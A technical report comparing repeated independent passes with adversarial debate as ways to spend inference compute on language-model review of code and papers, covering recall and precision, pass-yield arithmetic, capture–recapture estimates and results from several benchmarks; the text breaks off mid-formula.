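# Adversarial debate or independent passes: how to spend inference compute on language model review

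## What review asks of a model, and two ways to spend more compute on it

Language model review is the use of a large language model to look for faults in work that somebody has already produced: a change to a program, a scientific paper, a report for a client. The model reads the work and returns a list of what it takes to be wrong. Software teams do this at scale. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, counted more than 4.1 million merged pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub that AI review tools had commented on. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can read before it enters the shared code.)

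A single review by one model misses much of what is wrong, often most of it. The obvious remedy is to use more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses when it runs rather than during training. People measure it in model calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or money. A team can run the same review several times in separate sessions and pool the findings, or it can have one model challenge another's findings and the other respond. Researchers developed both methods mostly on questions with a single right answer, and review is a different kind of task.

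### A search with no known end

Review differs from a problem like 17 times 23, which has one answer, because the reviewer doesn't know how many faults there are to find. A pull request might contain none or thirty, and nothing in the text shows when the reviewer has found them all. Two reviewers can report entirely different faults and both be right. A reviewer can also fail in two ways, by missing a real fault or by reporting one that doesn't exist.

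In competitive programming, as in code review, a model can attempt the same task many times. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, gave models 216 contest problems under a cap of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. The contest site's automatic judge accepts or rejects each program, so one correct attempt in fifty is enough. But fifty reviews of a pull request produce fifty lists of reported issues, and somebody still has to work out which ones are real.

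Even experts don't find every issue in a pull request. Zhang and colleagues keep a set of 50 pull requests in which experts have labelled 136 issues. Curators have gone through the set several times, and each round found real issues that the one before had missed, with no sign of levelling off. At least three independent families of AI tools also agreed on each of 41 concerns that were not on the expert list. Many of the top ones turned out on inspection to be real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had flagged. Some entries on the expert list are themselves questionable. All 20 tools missed the same six entries, four of which are minor matters of style, and at least three other entries are wrong or debatable.

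Ordinary human review is no more complete. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed, about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. Any score that treats the human comments as a full list of issues will therefore count some real issues as mistakes.

### Scoring a list of findings

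In this report, an issue is a real fault in the work, whether or not anyone reports it. A finding is something a reviewer reports, which may be a real issue or a false alarm. A pass is one complete review by one model in a fresh session.

Take a report with 10 real issues. One pass returns 8 findings, of which 5 are real and 3 are false alarms. Recall, the share of real issues that the reviewer reports, is 5/10, or 50%. Precision, the share of findings that are real issues, is 5/8, or 62.5%. The usual way to squeeze the two into one number is F1, their harmonic mean:

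F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.625 × 0.5 / 1.125 = 55.6%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer therefore cannot get a good F1 by reporting everything, or by reporting only a single problem it is sure of.

Calculating recall requires the total number of issues, here 10, which nobody knows outside a made-up example. If a later reader finds two more issues in the report, recall falls to 5/12, about 42%, even though the review hasn't changed. If instead one of the three false alarms turns out to be an issue nobody had listed, precision rises to 75% and recall to 6/11, about 55%. All real recall figures depend on somebody's list of issues or somebody's tests.

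### How much one pass misses

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measured single passes directly. The benchmark holds 350 pull requests from 65 open-source repositories and uses the comments human engineers wrote during the actual review as its list of issues. Kumar ran eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests, calling each model once per pull request at each of three levels of context and asking for four to six issues per call. Another model then compared every finding with the human comments and labelled it confirmed (a person had raised the same issue), plausible (true of the code, but nobody had mentioned it) or fabricated (factually wrong, or about code the reviewer had not seen).

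Given little more than the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), the models caught between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had flagged, with an average of about 26%. Fabrications made up 19% of the findings from GPT-4o and 42% of those from Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the three levels of context. All eight models scored lower overall with the fullest context than with the diff alone.

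This does not quite mean that models miss three quarters of all issues. Several of the eight models were already old in 2026. Asking for four to six issues also limits recall when a pull request has a dozen comments, and the human comments are incomplete, which is why Kumar needed the "plausible" label. There is no human baseline, though earlier literature suggests that a second human reviewer might catch 50–70% of what the first one did.

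Recall varies widely across other benchmarks. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports 34% to 63% across seven models. On Zhang and colleagues' expert-labelled set, the median for 30 commercial review tools, which may make different numbers of model calls internally, is 46.7% recall at 44.5% precision. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Dong had a model decide whether to block short Python programs that pass their visible tests but fail hidden ones. A single reading caught 10.7% of them, but these programs had already survived one round of testing, so their faults are harder to find. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested two coding assistants on the instruction files that people write for AI agents, and reports recall of 3.9% for OpenCode and 3.2% for Claude.

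So a recall figure does not carry over from one benchmark to another, and even within one benchmark recall can vary with the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues also score tools on live GitHub data, where an issue counts if the developer went on to fix it. Recall there drops from 59.9% on changes of up to 50 lines to 26.0% on changes of 1,000 lines or more.

A model can also praise the part of a file that contains a defect, which leaves anyone who trusts the review worse informed than if they had never run it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes an instruction file that referred to a legacy folder that does not exist. The human reviewer had flagged the error, but OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points.

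A pass misses some issues by chance, which makes a second pass worth considering. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of one bug-finding system on the same snapshot of Pillow, a Python image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243 distinct findings, only 56 of which appeared in all ten runs. However, a longer list of findings may not contain proportionally more real issues.

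### Four designs, from no contact to full debate

Designs for spending the extra compute differ mainly in how much the participants see of each other.

With independent passes, reviewers don't see each other's work, so none can mislead another or talk it out of a finding. Each gets the report and the instructions, and the reviewers may be one model in several fresh sessions or several different models. A person, a program or another model then merges their lists, keeping either every finding or only those that enough reviewers reported. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tests a version called Multi-Review, which uses one additional model call to combine the reviews. F1 improved markedly whether the reviews came from repeated runs of one model or from different models.

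A checker is a model that sees the report and a finding, and accepts or rejects that finding once. This adds a little interaction between models, but only in one direction, because the reviewer can't respond. On the 10-issue report, a perfect checker would remove the 3 false alarms and leave the 5 real findings. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% because a checker can't add the 5 issues that nobody reported.

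When the reviewer can respond to the checker, the checker becomes a critic. The critic reads the report and the findings and looks for faults in them. The reviewer then defends, amends or withdraws each finding, and the critic may reply in another round. Each turn must process the exchange so far, so later turns use more compute than early ones. The critic can raise an issue that was on neither list, but it can also persuade the reviewer to drop a correct finding.

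In a full debate, one debater argues that a finding is a real issue and the other that it is not. They speak in turn, and both see the report and everything the opponent has said. A judge, who may be a model or a person, reads the exchange and decides. The judge may see the whole report, only the passages the debaters choose to reveal, or only the argument. In the experiments of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which use questions about short stories, the judge has no access to the story, whereas an earlier experiment gave judges a limited time with the text. A judge without the report cannot look up a disputed line and has to go by how the argument sounds. The compute needed also grows with the number of findings, since 8 findings require 8 debates, or one long debate that tries to cover them all.

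"Adversarial debate" here means both the exchange between reviewer and critic and the debate before a judge. Each has at least two turns in which models attack and defend, so a checker's single verdict does not count.

### Where repetition and argument came from

The best-known form of repetition is self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason through the same problem many times with random sampling, then took the most common final answer. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Wang and colleagues state that the method applies only where the answer comes from a fixed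 set, unless someone can define when two open-ended texts agree. This makes majority voting hard to use in review, because two passes may describe the same bug in different words, and an issue found in one pass out of eight can be as real as one found in all eight.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too hard for them to check. In its zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the winner. The theoretical case rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) later used the word for a less adversarial method meant to improve accuracy. Copies of a model answer a question separately, then read each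 other's answers and write new ones. Most of the experiments used three copies and two rounds. No copy is assigned a side, there is no judge, and the copies usually end up agreeing.

### Two meanings of "better"

A security team that will investigate every reported issue wants the list to include as many of the real issues as possible, while a maintainer with ten minutes to spare wants most entries to deserve attention. Which of the two methods ranks higher can depend on which of these goals the review serves.

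The 10-issue report can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that further passes would bring the pooled list to 20 findings, 8 of them real, and that spending the same money on debate would instead remove two of the three false alarms from the first list without losing any real findings. The last column is F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight: 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall).

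| | Findings | Real issues among them | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 8 | 5 | 50% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
| More passes, pooled | 20 | 8 | 80% | 40% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| One pass, then argument | 6 | 5 | 50% | 83.3% | 62.5% | 54.3% |

Debate has the higher F1 score, but the pooled passes have the higher F2. The extra passes lowered F1 even though they found three more real issues.

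Existing tools split in much the same way. Among the 15 that Zhang and colleagues rank on GitHub data, CodeRabbit comes first in recall and fourteenth in precision, while Graphite comes second in precision and fourteenth in recall. Most of the authors work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks, so the exact order deserves some caution, but the difference between the recall and precision rankings does not depend on which tool comes out ahead. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), in which the developers test their own system against others, reports 12–20% recall and 25–38% precision for that system. Anthropic's Claude Code, with two of the models they tried, reached 23–29% recall at 7–8% precision. At that precision, a reader checks about 13 findings for each one that matches a listed issue, compared with three or four for OpenCodeReview.

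The ranking of two auditing models can depend on which findings count as reports. Dong compared a model from a different vendor than the one that wrote the code with a stronger model from the same vendor, using eight readings each. When only findings that the auditor graded as serious enough to block the code counted, the other vendor's model caught 30.0% of the defective programs, about 26 percentage points more than the stronger model. When any finding counted, in an analysis that Dong labels exploratory, the stronger model caught 59.1% and the other vendor's model 34.5%. The stronger model also flagged more of the correct programs, 34.0% compared with 19.3%.

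## How independent passes add issues, and where they stop

How much a second pass adds depends on how likely each issue was to turn up in the first one. Let p be the chance that a single pass finds a particular issue. The pass misses it with probability 1 − p, and k passes in separate sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Summing over every issue in the work gives the number that k passes find on average:

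expected yield of k passes = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^k], summed over all issues

The formula gives the number of real issues in the union, the set of all distinct findings from all passes, kept without a vote. It leaves out false alarms, which also accumulate in the union, each with its own chance of appearing.

The multiplication assumes that the passes are independent for any given issue. This is almost guaranteed for fresh sessions of one model with one prompt, because the sessions share no information and p already reflects the model's strengths and weaknesses. A pass can still find issues in clusters. For example, it may catch three errors in the statistics section if it reads that section closely, and none if it skims. Clustering makes the number of issues found in a single pass less predictable but doesn't change the average. The sampling also has to be random, because if a model returned the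 same text every time, every p would be 0 or 1 and repetition would add nothing.

### Twenty issues, nine passes

This example uses invented numbers. A report contains 20 issues, of which eight are easy (p = 0.6), eight are moderate (p = 0.2), and four are hard (p = 0.02).

| Passes | Easy issues found (of 8) | Moderate (of 8) | Hard (of 4) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
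| 2 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 15.6 |

The second pass adds 3.3 issues and the ninth adds 0.3. Later passes add fewer because a pass only adds an issue if every earlier pass missed it. If each pass has probability p of finding a given issue, the chance that pass k + 1 is the first to find it is p(1 − p)^k. After three passes, an average of only 0.5 easy issues remain to be found. A fourth pass still reports about five easy issues, but earlier passes have already found nearly all of them.

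Extra passes rarely find the hard issues, which are blind spots for the model. A team would need 35 passes for an even chance of catching any particular one, and 149 for a 95% chance. After nine passes, an average of 3.3 of the four hard issues are still unfound, and they make up three quarters of all the issues that remain.

Recall from a single pass does not show how many issues repeated passes will find, because that also depends on how p is spread over the issues, which one pass cannot show. In the example, one pass finds 32% of the issues. A model with p = 0.32 for every issue would have the same single-pass recall, but nine passes would find 19.4 of the 20 issues, almost four more than in the example.

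### What repeated runs look like in practice

The ten identical runs on the Pillow image library give almost the same curve as the 20-issue example. *The History Is the Detector* reports that three runs recover, on average, 75.8% of everything the ten runs found between them, and five recover 85.7%. The corresponding figures in the 20-issue example are 73% and 86%.

The 86% is a share of what ten runs found, so it is not recall. In the example, ten passes find 15.9 of the 20 issues, so 86% of what they find is 68% of all the issues. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for Pillow, and many of its 243 findings may be false alarms.

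The Pillow runs also show that findings differ between runs mainly because the model judges the same code differently. Every run of that system starts from the same list of suspicious places in the code, and a model then judges each one. In 97.6% of cases where one run missed a finding that another reported, the model had examined the place and judged it harmless. A reviewer that reads without such a list can also miss an issue because it never considers the passage.

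A larger test suggests that p can vary much more between issues than in the 20-issue example. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 software repositories as they stood in January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and were fixed by the maintainers over the next 18 months. Coding agents then searched the old versions. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, found 15.9% of these bugs per run on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. If every bug had p = 0.159, five runs would have found 58%. A manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries as not real bugs, which is far too few to explain the difference. For this model, p must have been close to zero for most of the bugs.

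Other findings turn up in every run. Snyk, a security company, ran language models five times over the same JavaScript code and compared their findings with those of its own scanner. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that of the 158 scanner findings that a model matched at least once, 84.8% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 model findings that the scanner did not report, 13.7% appeared in all five runs and about half appeared only once. So nearly all the findings added by repeated runs were ones the scanner had not reported. They could be false alarms or real flaws that Snyk's scanner misses, and comparing them with its output cannot show which.

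Answers vary even less when the question is yes-or-no. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a hardware module and its specification and asked whether the module was correct. When three commercial models were sampled repeatedly, 93–94% of the modules received the same verdict all five times. The usual mistake was to reject a correct module, so repetition mostly repeated the same false alarms. But a verdict on one module leaves much less room for variation than a list of everything wrong with a report, so this result probably overstates how repetitive open-ended review is.

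### What a second model changes

A second model may not share the first one's blind spots. Suppose Model B matches the model in the example, Model A, on the easy and moderate issues but finds each of the four hard ones with probability 0.3 per pass. Five passes of A and four of B find about 18.1 issues on average, compared with 15.6 for nine passes of A. The whole gain comes from the hard issues, where the average number found rises from 0.7 to 3.1.

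Nine passes of Model B alone would find 18.8 issues, so this result is not due to mixing the models. B is at least as good as A on every issue, so each pass used on A would be slightly better used on B. So far, the example only supports using the better model.

A mixture beats both models only if each finds issues the other tends to miss. Suppose B also has a weakness and finds four of the eight moderate issues with p = 0.02 instead of 0.2. Nine passes of A then find 15.6 issues, nine of B find 16.0, and five of A with four of B find 17.4. An experiment meant to show the value of adding a different model therefore needs two baselines with the same number of calls: repeated passes by the original model and repeated passes by the new one. Many comparisons include only the first baseline, or neither.

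### Estimating the issues nobody has found

A smaller overlap between the issues two passes report suggests that more remain unfound. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, uses this overlap to estimate how many were missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) recounts that Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, and that Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. It applies to any search for a finite number of things by two or more searchers.

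Suppose one pass finds 10 real issues, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The pass with 8 issues caught 4 of the other's 10, so it seems to catch about 40% of what is there. If its 8 issues are 40% of the total, the total is 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ issues on the two lists and m on both:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two passes found 14 different issues between them, which leaves an estimated six that neither found. False alarms have to be removed from the lists before the estimate is calculated, because one that appears on a single list increases n₁ or n₂ without increasing m, which raises the estimate.

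The estimate assumes that all issues are equally easy to find, and they aren't. In the 20-issue example, two passes of Model A find on average 6.48 issues each, with 3.2 in common. The formula gives 6.48 × 6.48 / 3.2 = 13.1 issues in total. Together the two passes find 9.8 distinct issues, so a team would conclude that about three remain when the true number is about ten.

The estimate is too low because the issues a pass finds are mostly easy ones. Model A finds 32% of all the issues in a pass, but 49% of those that an earlier pass already reported, and the formula uses the 49% as the model's recall. Hard issues rarely appear on either list, so the calculation has almost no data on them. With two passes of the same model, the estimate is close to (Σp)² / Σp², where p is the chance that a pass finds a given issue. This equals the true number of issues only if p is the same for every issue,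 and is otherwise lower. If two different models are good at finding different issues, their lists overlap little and the estimate can be too high.

Software engineers ran into these problems with human inspectors. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, Eick and colleagues applied capture–recapture to inspections of software designs, and several groups developed the idea further. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) evaluated the available versions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, and recommended a model in which defects have different chances of detection, with the jackknife estimator. For k passes, the simplest jackknife adds (k − 1)/k times the number of issues that only one pass found to the number in the union. Five passes of Model A find 13.7 issues, 4.3 of them only once, which gives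 an estimate of 17.1, still short of 20 but much closer than 13.1.

Better estimates take more passes. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. Four passes by a model cost far less than four human inspectors, but the estimates can still be wrong. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used two real requirements documents from a student project, with naturally occurring defects, and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. They were still useful for deciding whether a document needed another inspection, which is less demanding than counting the remaining defects.

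If nobody has separated the real issues from the false alarms, the jackknife estimates how many different findings, true or false, the system would ever report. For Pillow, 55 of the 243 findings appeared in just one of ten runs, so the estimate is 243 + 0.9 × 55, or about 290.

### Song's experiment with a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared another pass by the same model with a pass by a different one, and included the two baselines needed for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted one error of each of five types in every artifact, for a total of 150. The types were factual errors, internal contradictions, failures to handle the context of use, gaps in recovery from problems, and missing functionality.

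Song compared ten review conditions, running each three times per artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. Claude reviewed its own work in four conditions, including one in which a fresh session saw only the artifact. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed Claude's work in the other six, each with and without the original request. A program matched the findings to planted errors by line number, keywords and error type.

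As single reviewers, the models did not differ much. A fresh Claude session had an F1 of 28.6% and GPT-5.4 had 32.3%, which is not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside models, scored 24.0%. (Asking Claude for a second round in the same conversation gave the lowest score of all, in line with Song's earlier reports on repeated rounds and staged pipelines.)

Pooling two reviews made a bigger difference. Two fresh Claude sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session, working from the same artifact-only prompt, found 85 (56.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0) remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .006).

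The other baseline was two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 artifacts where no session had failed, they found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), while the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%). The difference of 4.1 points is not significant, and its interval, from −2.1 to 10.3, is consistent with either a real benefit from mixing or none. Replacing the second Claude review with GPT-5.4 clearly helped in this experiment, but GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own (39.8% recall, against 27.1% for Claude with the same prompt). Most of the gain could therefore come from using a better reviewer, as with Model B before it acquired a weakness.

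#### Overlap within and across models

Song also measured how much the reviews agreed, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of issues both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average. Claude overlapped with GPT-5.4 by 46.1% and with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36.5%, so different models seem to find somewhat different errors.

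However, part of that gap may come from differences in list length. If one reviewer finds 60 issues and another finds 30, their overlap cannot exceed 50%, even if the longer list includes every issue on the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the fewest errors of any reviewer and also had the lowest overlap with Claude. For this reason, Song treats the overlap figures as descriptive.

Even the mixed pair overlapped more than chance would predict. In the run behind the headline result, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Two reviewers with those totals who found errors independently would have covered about 64%, but this pair covered 56.7%. Both models tended to find the same easy errors. Neither found the other 65, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only to 58.0%.

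Because Song knows how many errors were planted, these figures can also test capture–recapture. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. A team with only the two lists would estimate that 17 errors remained, when 65 of the planted errors did.

The models had different strengths. On code, fresh Claude sessions had the highest F1, at 40.7%. On the tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer scored higher (30.1–42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4–24.5%). Detection rates for missing functionality were low for Claude and all three outside models, between 14% and 21%, perhaps because it is harder to notice something that isn't there.

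Outside reviewers also introduced their own kind of false positive, caused by gaps in their knowledge. These made up 187 of their 1,995 false positives, according to a keyword-based count. In most of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was absent from the reviewer's training data.

#### Problems with the data

Song discloses unusually serious problems with the records, most of them affecting the same-model side of the comparison. Nobody kept the raw output of the 360 Claude sessions. The session that launched them transcribed their findings into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run of same-conversation review, 92% of the finding descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run. The two-review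 comparison with fresh Claude sessions doesn't use that run, but Song regards the remaining Claude records as unverified too. The analysis also leaves out 14 outside-model sessions that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, so the results for those models cover only successful calls.

The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the matching program compared keywords with error descriptions in Korean, so it could have missed correct findings. The program can also credit a finding that names the right line but the wrong problem, and nobody checked its matches by hand. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so the agent might have had access to the answer key, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mentions it.

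The headline pairing was also not typical, because it uses the best of the three fresh Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Over all combinations of runs, pairs of Claude sessions covered 30.0–42.7% of the errors and mixed pairs covered 44.7–56.7%. The ranges don't overlap, which supports the direction of the result, but they reuse the same few runs and so aren't a replication. Song also matched only the number of calls. Token counts exist only for the Gemini sessions, so one GPT-5.4 review may have used several times as many tokens as one Claude review, or far fewer.

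Song ran a partial check on published outputs from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in model responses. A mixed pair of reviewers scored half a percentage point higher than two reviews by one model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Song counts this as neither a replication nor a contradiction, because the task was to say whether a whole response contained an error and the models dated from early 2024.

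A smaller case study tested changing the instructions instead of the model. Three models audited two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and an architect. Reports by one model from different viewpoints had a mean overlap of 0.228, compared with 0.152 for reports by different models from the same viewpoint. Both are low, so a team with access to only one model might get some variety by changing the prompt. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and two lists of unrelated false alarms would also overlap little.

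### Six models on scientific papers

Song's artifacts were short and machine-written. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in real scientific papers in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. One language model proposed changes, such as a flipped sign, a false claim, a gap in a proof or a misread result, and another removed those that looked like typos or weren't errors. The team then ran several review systems with six models and counted how many planted errors they caught.

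The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. On the 24 papers that all six models reviewed, it caught 71.6% of the errors with GPT-5.5 and 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. The four cheaper models caught between 33.0% and 55.8%. All six together caught 83.3%, 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 alone (95% interval 8.1 to 15.1).

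This is good evidence that the other models catch errors that one GPT-5.5 review misses. It does not show that adding different models works better than rerunning the best one, because the union combines six reviews and is compared with only one. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a union of six GPT-5.5 runs. Using more compute within a single review helped about as much as adding five models. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when a single prompt asked it to review the whole paper, and reading passage by passage raised that by 11.8 points.

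Together, the six models still missed 16.7% of the errors. Their individual recall figures imply that they would have missed less than 1% if their misses were independent. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the gap. In a hand check of 40 planted errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous, a combined 17.5%, which is close to the share that every model missed. The rest of the gap would come from real errors that models from several companies all tend to miss. An expert would have to read the missed cases to tell these errors from flaws in the benchmark.

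Nguyen and colleagues also compared which paragraphs Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the four cheaper models (counted as one group) commented on. Of the paragraphs that at least one group commented on, all three did so for 31.6% in papers with planted errors and 10.1% in ordinary conference papers. This may be because a planted error draws every reviewer to the same spot, while an ordinary paper has many places for a mild objection. If so, experiments with planted errors overstate how much models agree in daily use. Both figures are also loose measures of agreement, since two reviewers may object to different things in the same paragraph.

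Claude Opus 4.7 was the second-best reviewer by recall, but it added little coverage to a panel that already had the other five models. On the papers with planted errors, it commented on only 0.73 paragraphs per paper that no other model had flagged, compared with 6.36 for GPT-5.5.

On 70 conference papers, human reviewers still raised about nine concerns per paper that none of three AI systems flagged, typically about novelty, scope or motivation. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole. Running the same systems more times is unlikely to close this gap, because the prompts and the models all direct attention to individual passages.

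The planted-error results cover only recall, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms the six-model union contains. A public version of OpenAIReview gives a rough idea of what readers object to. Users voted on 690 of its 27,587 comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. A model classed 109 of the disliked comments as false positives and another 49 as trivial.

### A log from one software team

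Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied reviews from ordinary work, with no planted errors. Over two months, a software team collected about 450 reviews of some 185 artifacts. Stone scored the 18 code artifacts that had independent reviews from several models and a list of issues the team had confirmed. The lists contained 154 issues in total. Each artifact had two to four model reviewers, drawn from five companies. The paper is an unreviewed draft by one person about one codebase, so it deserves less weight than the number of reviews might suggest.

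No model found more than 64.3% of the confirmed issues in the work it reviewed, and most found about half. Of the confirmed issues, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model. The median overlap between models from different companies was about 0.37, close to Song's figures. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, which reviewed many of the same artifacts, had 27 of 76 issues in common.

Stone's estimate of what each additional provider contributes is less reliable. According to the log, one provider covers 33.6% of the issues on average, two cover 57.1%, three 74.6%, four 88.7% and five 100%. The figure for five providers has to be 100%, because the list of issues consists almost entirely of what these models found. The figure for one provider is too low, because it measures every provider against all 154 issues, including those in artifacts that the provider never reviewed. Google's Gemini 3.1 found 6 of the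 39 issues in the artifacts it reviewed, or 15.4%, but is counted as finding 6 of 154, or 3.9%. Some of the apparent gain from a second provider therefore comes from reviewing more files, which another session of the first model could also have done.

Stone acknowledges that the log has no identical repeated runs, and recommends different providers over repeated passes by one model even though the team never tested repeated passes under comparable conditions. A Claude model also helped draft the list of confirmed issues, and Claude models were among the reviewers, so Stone does not give a fine ranking of the models. The overlap figures are more reliable than the coverage curve because they use only artifacts that both models reviewed. They support the modest conclusion that a single review of this team's code missed many issues that another model could find.

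### Mistakes that models share

Models may make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

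Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A team that builds a panel from the best model of each leading company may therefore get less variety than it expects. In a newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

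These figures do not translate directly into missed issues. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and check whether the wrong answers match. The yield of a second reviewer depends on how often it succeeds where the first failed. On the Colombian questions, the models' errors were very similar, yet at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A union of the models' answers would contain nearly all the right ones, but somebody would still have to recognise them.

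In review, two models that share a misconception may both report the same non-existent bug, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues demonstrate a related effect by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was especially large for models from the same company.

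The direct evidence on open-ended bug-finding concerns the types of bug that models report. Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs in their benchmark into 33 types and found that all ten models reported a similar mix, which differed from what maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic, faulty comparisons and other local errors made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a variant the program should accept, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Most of the agents' findings were real, since a panel of models confirmed 84% of those that matched nothing on the maintainers' list. Adding another of these ten models to a review panel would probably turn up more real bugs, but mostly of the types the panel already reports.

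## Merging the findings: union, voting and checking

Nine passes over one report produce nine lists of findings, but the person fixing the report needs one. Merging the lists takes two steps. A person or, more often, another model groups the findings that describe the same issue, and then a rule determines which groups go into the final list. The rule can keep every group (the union), only those that enough passes reported (a vote), or only those that a checker accepts. Either step can lose issues that the passes found.

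### Grouping reports of the same issue

Suppose one reviewer writes that a function crashes on an empty list, and another writes that line 40 divides by zero. These may well be the same bug, since averaging an empty list means dividing by its length. A program that compares wording or line numbers could easily count them as two findings, particularly if the first reviewer pointed to the line that calls the function. A language model is more likely to match them. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* that GitHub's Copilot code review uses one model call to remove duplicates before a vote.

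If the grouping step misses a match, a union just lists the same issue twice, but a vote can drop it. Two passes that describe one issue in different words leave two entries with one vote each, and a threshold of two removes both.

If the grouping step wrongly merges two different bugs into one entry, the reader may fix the bug that the entry describes, close the entry and miss the other bug. A wrong match can also turn two unrelated false alarms about the same line into a single entry with two votes. Attaching the original findings to each merged entry at least lets the reader notice such mistakes.

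### What a vote removes

The 20-issue example has not included false alarms so far. Suppose the model can also raise 40 different false alarms about the same report, each with a probability of 0.1 per pass. One pass then returns an average of 6.5 real issues and 4 false alarms, so its precision is 62%.

The yield formula already gives the union, for false alarms as well as for issues. For a threshold of two, the chance that a finding survives k passes is

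1 − (1 − p)^k − k × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

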